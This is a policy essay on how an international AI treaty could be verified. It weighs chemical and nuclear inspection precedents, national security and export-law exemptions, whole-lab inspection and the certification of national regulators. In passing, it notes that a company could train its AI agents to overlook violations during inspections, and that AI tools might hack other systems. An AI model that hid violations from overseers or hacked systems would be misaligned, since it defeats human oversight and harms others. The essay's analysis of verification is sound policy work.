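In 1984, Vice President George Bush presented a US draft treaty in Geneva that would have allowed chemical weapons inspections anywhere, at any time, with no right of refusal. But in 1998 Congress passed a law that lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the inspection may threaten national security. A refusal would still breach the Chemical Weapons Convention, because countries cannot use their own laws to justify breaking a treaty.

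The act also bans sending samples collected in the United States to foreign laboratories, as the Senate had demanded. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), both provisions aimed to protect national security and proprietary information, but the convention's supporters feared other countries would copy them. Amy Smithson had made the same objection in her 1998 article *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. She expected inspectors to need outside laboratories only rarely, because they carry their own equipment, but thought that in those cases the analysis could determine whether a country had cheated. She added that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the inspections without these exemptions.

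The fear was well founded. Four years after the treaty took effect, Tucker reported in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that India and Russia were taking steps to duplicate the American exemptions. He also listed a third exemption, which sharply limited how many US plants were subject to declaration and routine inspection. Tucker considered the right of refusal the most damaging, even if no president ever used it, because Washington could hardly object when a country such as Iran did the same. He suggested that President George W. Bush promise not to use it, so that the United States could request an inspection abroad without inviting the same refusal.

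No state has requested a challenge inspection, so the president's power to block one is untested. In an AI treaty, the effect of such a power would depend on the voting rules. Under the November MIRI draft, the United States could already veto an inspection in the Council, so a similar national law would add little. The September draft leaves out that veto, and an American law of this kind would restore it. China would almost certainly want the same power.

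A ban on exporting samples would do less harm. The AI equivalent would forbid inspectors to send checkpoints, code or logs abroad. Chemical inspectors may need a better laboratory than the portable one they bring, but AI evaluators can run most tests on the developer's own machines. If every member adopted the ban, the CTB could not build up a collection of companies' models.

### The national security exclusion

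The United States accepted the Additional Protocol on different terms from most countries. It already has nuclear weapons, and a Senate committee report noted that it had no obligation to accept the protocol. Congress explains in the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty—United States Additional Protocol Implementation* that the country joined to support the inspection system and encourage others to do the same.

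Article 1.b of the American version lets the United States exclude activities of "direct national security significance", along with associated locations and information. The defence procurement rule *National security exclusion* allows it to make these exclusions unilaterally. The U.S. Code bars the IAEA from every current or former Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance and forbids the government to declare these sites, so the country does not have to list what it is withholding.

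| | CWC law (1998) | Additional Protocol law (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| If the owner refuses an ordinary visit | Administrative warrant | Administrative warrant |
| Inspection of a suspected violation | Criminal warrant | Administrative warrant |
| National security | President may refuse an inspection | Government excludes sites in advance |
| Samples | No analysis abroad | No environmental sampling under Articles 5 and 9 unless the president approves |
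| Escorts | Federal employees, normally including an FBI agent | Federal personnel at all times |

Congress tightly restricted environmental sampling to limit what inspectors could learn. The president can approve such sampling in the United States only if it is necessary to improve the IAEA's ability to find secret nuclear work in countries without nuclear weapons. Congress specified that setting a good example by allowing sampling does not meet this requirement.

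Other countries can tolerate the exclusion because they already know the United States has nuclear weapons. But under an AI treaty, the United States and China would be the two countries that most needed checking, and a single excluded cluster could be enough for a banned training run. If both countries claimed the American exclusion, each could hide such a cluster without breaking the rules on declarations, and neither could complain about the other.

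The word "associated" could also extend the exclusion to private companies. Under the procurement rule, a defence contractor that must report nuclear activities under the protocol notifies the Pentagon, which carries out a security assessment. An AI company that rented part of a data centre to the armed forces might likewise ask for the whole building to be excluded. Article VII of the November MIRI draft at least keeps sensitive clusters on the register and subject to some form of monitoring. An AI treaty would need to state clearly that national law cannot exempt those clusters.

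### Export rules and Chinese law

Under the US Export Administration Regulations, letting a foreign national see controlled technology or source code inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". A conversation or a visual inspection can be enough if it reveals the technology. An American engineer who showed controlled training code to a Chinese inspector in California could therefore need a licence.

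The rule applies only to controlled items, so its reach depends on what the government lists. In January 2025, the government published controls on the weights of private models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but in May it announced that it would rescind them. The MIRI limit is a hundred times lower than that threshold, so new models that comply with it would fall well below the threshold, though older private models might exceed it. Technology that a company has already published is generally exempt.

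The regulations already contain licence exceptions for the IAEA's safeguards work and the OPCW's inspections. The government could write another for AI inspectors, but Congress might not let it. When the U.S. Senate approved the CWC, it required the president to certify that nothing in the convention obliged the country to weaken its export controls. Under a similar condition, the United States could join an AI treaty and admit Chinese inspectors but still forbid companies to show them the code.

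China's laws raise the same problem. Its Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without government approval. This ban might not cover treaty inspectors, but an engineer would be unwise to rely on that. The state secrets law (revised in 2024) and the counter-espionage law (revised in 2023) give officials broad discretion to decide what information is too sensitive to share.

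In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Inspectors abroad could therefore probably still test a Chinese model by sending it questions, but sending a checkpoint to a foreign CTB facility could require permission. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases, which would make it easier to inspect the many Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

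If the Chinese government wanted an AI treaty to work, it could approve the necessary disclosures, just as Washington could issue licences. But case-by-case approval would also let either government delay an inspection without formally refusing it. An American company could also challenge an inspection in court, even if the president supported it. In China, obstruction would more likely come from officials, because a company would have little chance of resisting a determined government. The treaty could reduce these risks by requiring every member to pass the exemptions for inspectors before the agreement took effect.

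### Chemical companies and drug companies

National laws reflect what industries ask for, and two industries responded to arms inspections very differently. The US chemical industry's main trade association advised CWC negotiators for years, and companies offered their plants for practice inspections. This gave them influence over the rules on managed access and confidential information. The industry then supported ratification and, according to Issues in Science and Technology, accepted the work of reporting data and hosting inspectors.

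The chemical industry also had a commercial reason to want the United States to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined. Outside critics were more hostile than the companies. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* argued that the inspections were highly intrusive yet inadequate to catch a government determined to cheat.

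Once inspections began, American officials were more protective of company secrets than the companies themselves. Tucker writes that inspected firms were generally prepared to compromise over access, but US officials refused. The OPCW retaliated by inspecting the same sites repeatedly. The United States had also declared its chemical plants three years late, so European firms received most of the early inspections. In 1999, European states refused to accept any more until the United States complied.

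Drug companies were much less willing to accept inspections for biological weapons. From 1995 to 2001, diplomats in Geneva negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The main US pharmaceutical association opposed routine visits to its members' sites. It had a stronger case than the chemical industry, because a drug company's most valuable possession may be a microbe that it has spent years improving. Inspectors who swab a fermenter may take away living cells that a rival could grow, rather than the trace of product they would get from a reactor in a chemical plant.

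The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. Its representative argued that the text would put national security and confidential business information at risk without doing much to catch cheats. Commercial secrecy was one of several causes of the collapse. Daley also lists disputes over biodefence (research into protection against biological attack) and export controls. That September, the *New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects, including a test model of a germ bomb. Some developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen Western restrictions on trade in biological equipment.

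European governments supported the draft even though their countries also had large drug companies. This suggests that industry's objections alone were not enough to defeat the protocol. The objections probably made it easier for the American government, which already disliked the text, to reject it.

AI companies have secrets like those of drug companies, since model weights are as easy to copy as a microbe and the best methods are often unpublished. Like chemical companies, they would also lose out if their countries didn't join an agreement. The MIRI drafts would deny AI chips to those countries, which would give companies a strong reason to want their governments to join. The chemical industry's history suggests involving AI companies early in the drafting and holding trial inspections at their sites, as long as governments remember that the companies also have an interest in weak rules.

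### What AI companies accept in late 2026

AI companies already invite specialists to test new models before release, and the EU's AI Act gives European officials a legal right to deeper access. In the United States, access still depends mostly on the companies' consent.

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also promised to try to stop their AI tools from hacking into other systems. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

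Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the agreement will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

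The accord is only weak evidence that companies would accept treaty inspectors. A company that hires its own auditor can choose a firm it trusts, have it sign a confidentiality agreement and sue if the auditor breaks it. The auditor also starts from what the designers intended, while a treaty inspector would ask whether the company had trained a forbidden model on purpose.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress that was not law as of early December 2026, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that it has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The evaluators would work for the companies' own government, and existing US law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorisation. Companies would therefore have much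 less to fear from them than from inspectors who report to the Chinese government.

Such evaluators could still make foreign inspections easier. American officials who escort chemical inspectors need to know enough about a plant to tell a real secret from an excuse, and few officials could do that today in an AI company. After a few years inside the companies, government evaluators could help negotiate facility agreements, escort inspectors and advise judges on whether a foreign accusation was plausible. They could also help the government learn what its own companies were hiding, though some companies might object to this more than to a foreign inspection.

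## Two alternatives to shielding secrets site by site

Managed access requires inspectors and their hosts to bargain over each room and screen. Two proposals would avoid most of that bargaining. The first, whole-lab inspection, would let foreign inspectors see almost everything in an AI company. The second would certify national regulators and normally keep foreign inspectors out of companies.

### How whole-lab inspection would work

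AI Frontiers published the proposal in August 2026 and credited the idea to Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. The United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around offices and data centres, question employees and examine hardware. They would also have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and computing records, so they would see about as much as the company's head of information security.

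Much of the equipment already exists. According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes and constantly save logs of experiments and computing jobs. A company would mainly have to give the inspectors accounts on these systems. The inspectors could search the records with the company's own AI agents or with outside agents that the inspectors trusted. However, a company could train its own agents to overlook a violation, and an outside agent would have to run on the company's premises to keep the company's messages from leaving.

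Inspectors could use this access to enforce rules that a FLOP limit cannot, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves. They would pick out the jobs using the most computing power and check whether those jobs were for such research. They could also measure how much a model had improved during post-training and block its release if the improvement was too large.

A banned project inside an inspected company would be hard to keep secret. If 30 engineers worked on it and each independently had a 5 per cent chance of giving it away, there would be a 79 per cent chance that at least one did. Managers could lower that figure by rehearsing a cover story, but they would also have to make the logs match it.

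### Whether the secrets have already leaked

The AI Frontiers proposal argues that AI companies cannot keep secrets from a determined state, even without inspections. Engineers change employers, publish research and describe breakthroughs on the company's internal chat. A foreign government can bribe or coerce staff, break into networks or plant spyware in equipment before delivery. The proposal therefore expects any country that raced ahead to lose its methods to its rival, and concludes that inspections would change little.

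The premise is partly right, but theft is usually incomplete. Suppose a leading model depends on 20 unpublished methods, and spies have an 80 per cent chance of obtaining each one. They would get 16 on average, but their chance of getting all 20 is only about 1 per cent. An inspector with access to the code could find all 20, along with records of the experiments that failed. A company that discovers a thief can also cut off the thief's access, but it could not do that to an inspector with a treaty right to be there.

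Chinese companies' large distillation campaigns also suggest that theft is harder than AI Frontiers assumes, because a developer that already had a rival's weights and code would have much less reason to run one. This evidence is indirect, since an intelligence service may hold stolen secrets that it has not shared with its country's companies. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that the US government and American AI companies are now clamping down on tactics that Chinese developers have long relied on.

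Open access could also make further theft easier. AI Frontiers does not list model weights among the things inspectors would read. But a company's messages may contain passwords, network plans and reports of unfixed security flaws, which an inspector could pass to hackers in their own country. Software could remove the passwords first, though that would bring back a little of the shielding the proposal is meant to avoid.

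### Who would gain more

Even without the weights, inspectors could learn a company's methods from its code, and they could often learn why those methods work from its engineers' messages. That knowledge can save a rival months of experiments.

During a slowdown, however, those methods would be less useful than in a race. A Chinese company that copied an American technique would have to use it in front of American inspectors, who could read its code. This argument is a better defence of whole-lab inspection than the claim that everything has already leaked, but it does not cover use in a military laboratory or after the agreement has collapsed.

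The exchange would also be uneven, because American companies would probably reveal more that was new to the other side. Several Chinese developers already publish their models, and Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says that DeepSeek intends to keep releasing its weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says that America has about ten times as much computing power as China, a lead worth one to two years. Inspectors could not take those chips home, but they could learn methods for using chips more efficiently.

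Chinese companies have another reason for secrecy, because their records might show how they obtained restricted American chips or copied American models. Washington could use that evidence to impose sanctions, so the treaty would need a rule against using inspection records that way, or an amnesty for past conduct.

An uneven exchange can still be worthwhile if the leading state values a verified slowdown more than the methods it gives up, but companies may disagree. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. Two American companies that could not settle terms for testing products already on sale are unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors into their message archives. *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan,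 2026) reports that Chinese technology companies refused to meet a visiting delegation of advisers to the US Congress in July. Both governments would probably have to compel their companies to take part.

AI Frontiers describes a global scheme but gives only the United States and China a role in it. If inspectors stayed out of France, a French developer would keep its secrets, but an American company could move forbidden research to Paris. If American and Chinese inspectors entered France, the exchange would be as one-sided as the unfiltered sharing in the November MIRI draft, and the two governments would see far more of the French developer's material than under that draft. Whole-lab inspection could also expose foreign customers' data, such as patient records that a German hospital had sent to an American company's support staff.

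### Projects outside the inspected companies

Inspectors inside known companies cannot see a secret project elsewhere. AI Frontiers proposes looking for one by making the main chip producers hand over their production and sales records. Inspectors would compare the total number of chips in those records with the number they had seen, then check satellite images and electricity use.

A weakness in this plan is that Nvidia's records could show that smuggled chips exist, but not which building they are in. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that Chinese companies and the Chinese military have $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips. At MIRI's 2025 prices, that sum would buy about 320,000 H100s, enough for 64 clusters the size of the hypothetical military one. A treaty would at least give both governments a reason to help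 find the chips, whereas China has no such reason under American export controls.

Readers debated the same weakness on the forum LessWrong, where the AI Frontiers article also appeared. One objected that a classified site would not be open to inspectors, and that national security officials would resist giving up an advantage in such an important technology. Someone replied that chip factories are very hard to hide, and that a state's refusal to reveal what its chips were doing would justify sabotaging them. The person compared this with uranium enrichment, where states may pressure a country that refuses inspectors and even destroy its plants.

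That threat is much less credible between the United States and China. Israel and the United States bombed enrichment plants in a country without nuclear weapons, whereas an attack on a Chinese or American military data centre could start a war between two nuclear powers. Sabotage through the chip supply chain would be less dangerous, but it would work slowly against a country that already had enough chips.

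AI Frontiers also points out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads by hand at each other's bases for more than two decades. This is good evidence that rivals can admit inspectors to very sensitive places. But under New START, the host could cover the warheads on a missile, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The precedent supports managed access better than open access. Amodo would apply a similar principle to AI by having companies prove narrow claims, such as that a set of chips is only running finished models.

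### Certifying a country's regulator

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose leaving the inspection of companies to their own governments. A new International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries rather than companies or models. The process would work as follows:

1. The IAIO develops minimum standards with national regulators and companies.
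2. Each country turns these standards into law and gives a regulator the power to enforce them.
3. The IAIO examines both the law and how well the regulator enforces it, then decides whether to certify the country.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

In one version, the national regulator would separately license models above a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP, companies that train with large amounts of computing power, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A developer would tell its regulator in advance about the training method, data and hardware, and the regulator could check that the project ran on the declared machines. Trager and colleagues would therefore license training runs that MIRI would ban.

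A country could lose its own certificate if it kept trading with uncertified ones. This rule is meant to keep states from leaving others to bear the cost of imposing sanctions, a common problem. A state that wanted to avoid imposing restrictions would have to change the rules or risk losing its own market access. Trager and colleagues concede that the arrangement could fall apart if a few large markets left.

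Trade restrictions would affect some developers more than others. Chinese AI companies have much to lose because they earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, the Asia Society reports. DeepSeek would be less vulnerable because it is partly state-owned and investors expect the government to support it. Customs officers cannot stop people from downloading a model whose weights are public. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export controls to need further development.

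### The aviation precedent

The proposal borrows from aviation regulation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, sets minimum safety standards, audits how well each government oversees its airlines and airports, and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground aircraft, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether other countries meet ICAO standards and can bar the airlines of those that do not. China and the European Union have related rules, so countries have a strong reason to comply if their airlines want to fly to the largest markets.

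The system also helps weak regulators. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there. The IAIO could similarly help small countries that lack AI specialists, or inspect companies for those countries at their request.

Aviation is an encouraging precedent for cooperation but a poor one for catching secret violations. A crash is public, and investigators can often trace it to poor oversight, whereas a banned training run may leave no sign outside the building. Governments also want safe flights because their own citizens are on board, but a government might benefit from a domestic company's secret AI project.

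Even in aviation, regulators sometimes trust their own country's manufacturers too much. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. After two fatal crashes, China grounded the aircraft in March 2019, two days before the United States did. Other countries could act because they knew about the crashes, but they would have no comparable warning of a hidden AI model.

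### Which secrets stay at home

Under certification, a company would normally not share its code, data or weights with anyone beyond its own government. The IAIO would examine the national regulator's powers, procedures and results. Trager and colleagues chose this design partly because they think that if an international body examined the most advanced companies, their methods would probably spread.

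The standards could still reveal some secrets. Suppose an American company discovers a method that trains an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would then have to fall to 10^23 to remain equally strict. If the United States asked the IAIO for that change, other countries could guess that someone had found a tenfold improvement, even without knowing how it worked.

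Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO sometimes accept a recommended standard without the technical reasons behind it. A government could also privately brief the organisation's head and a few staff, as states have done when giving intelligence to the IAEA. Both methods limit leaks but make it harder to persuade everyone else that the standard is necessary.

### Whether a rival would believe the regulator

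Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, once compared his agency's work to the inspection of lifts, and said people might be less reassured by a sign saying that "the owner of the house has inspected it". A national regulator is independent of the company, but a rival state may still see its inspections as a country inspecting itself.

Each government has reasons to protect its leading companies. China partly owns DeepSeek. In the United States, Nvidia's board dismissed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026 and reinstated him 11 days later. ChinaTechNews reports that the board cited "input from senior levels of the United States government". A Chinese official might reasonably doubt that an American regulator would report Nvidia for false sales records.

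Even an honest regulator may be unable to find violations. *Local detours on a narrow path* uses cases from Chinese technology regulation and other sectors to explain why treaty mechanisms might fail inside China's system. If local officials helped a company hide a training run, Beijing might have nothing to report. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that responsibility is spread across many Chinese agencies, none of which has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced AI. The United States has no federal law that assigns this role either. California has its own law on frontier AI, but a state regulator could not answer for the whole country.

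An auditor could look for signs that a regulator's oversight is weak. One model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering. FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* explains that experts from several countries assess another member, which must prove that its system works. An AI auditor might check how often the regulator had visited data centres, whom it had fined and whether its chip records matched manufacturers' sales.

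Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, argues that finance is a better precedent for AI than nuclear arms control, because private companies compete across borders in both finance and AI. Wagman, who chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), proposes that independent panels assess both states and companies, with market access as the reward. She reports that more than 120 countries have adopted the FATF framework for cryptocurrencies that she helped shape. This shows that states respond to this kind of pressure, but not that they would report a violation by a strategically important company.

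The FATF timetable is also too slow for AI. AMLP Forum's *FATF’s fifth round procedures introduce a risk-based, time-sensitive evaluation cycle* says that countries are evaluated every six years and have three years to fix their main deficiencies. At the speeds MIRI assumes, a cluster of 5,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP more than 900 times in six years. RUSI's *It’s Time to Reform and Refocus the Financial Action Task Force* reports that the final stage of evaluations is often politicised and that assessors fit the work into evenings and weekends. An IAIO would need full-time staff and much more frequent audits.

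Trager and colleagues allow states to make their own checks, as the FAA does, and suggest that some states could agree to direct monitoring of their companies in return for chips. Both measures would make certificates more credible, but they would also bring foreign inspectors back into companies, and states would again have to decide what the host may shield.

### How the three approaches compare

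| | Managed access | Whole-lab inspection | Certification of regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets exposed | Whatever the host cannot shield without leaving the question open | Code, methods, messages and plans, though not necessarily weights | Little beyond the home government, apart from hints in the standards |
| Cheating detected | Good for hardware; weaker for code and finished training runs | Very good inside inspected companies; weak at hidden sites | Good if the regulator is capable and honest; poor if it protects a company |
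| Time to set up | Basic rules could copy the CWC; equipment that reveals only a result would take years | Potentially months with strong political support | Probably years where no capable regulator exists |
| Reliance on trust | Moderate: inspectors must accept some substitute evidence | Low about compliance; high about how the other state will use the secrets | High: other states must believe the regulator |

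The estimate that whole-lab inspection would take months assumes that governments can quickly change the warrant and export laws that would obstruct it. Trager and colleagues want states to agree on the IAIO's structure within six months of a summit, but setting up and testing regulators would take longer. The Asia Society expects even a flexible set of US-Chinese arrangements to take at least one to two years.

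The best choice depends on how much harm a violation would do. Certification seems adequate for rules on ordinary commercial products, where a missed violation does limited damage and other countries can restrict sales. It is much too weak for a ban on superintelligence, because a single protected company could defeat the ban. Whole-lab inspection makes more sense if governments believe a dangerous breakthrough is close and they cannot wait for better equipment. Managed access falls between the two, giving up some certainty to protect most unrelated secrets.

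A treaty could also combine these approaches. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, treats oversight, technical proofs and monitoring infrastructure as complementary. For example, national regulators could do the routine work while foreign inspectors used managed access to check a random sample of it. If a regulator approved 200 training runs a year and falsified 10 of the approvals, inspectors who examined 40 at random would have about a 90 per cent chance of selecting at least one false approval. Most companies would not see a foreign inspector in a given year, but the regulator would risk losing its certificate each time it falsified an approval.

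Neither alternative solves the problem of the military cluster. Trager and colleagues exclude AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes, and whole-lab inspection covers companies. To check an army base, the other side would need either managed access or intelligence good enough to make inspectors unnecessary.
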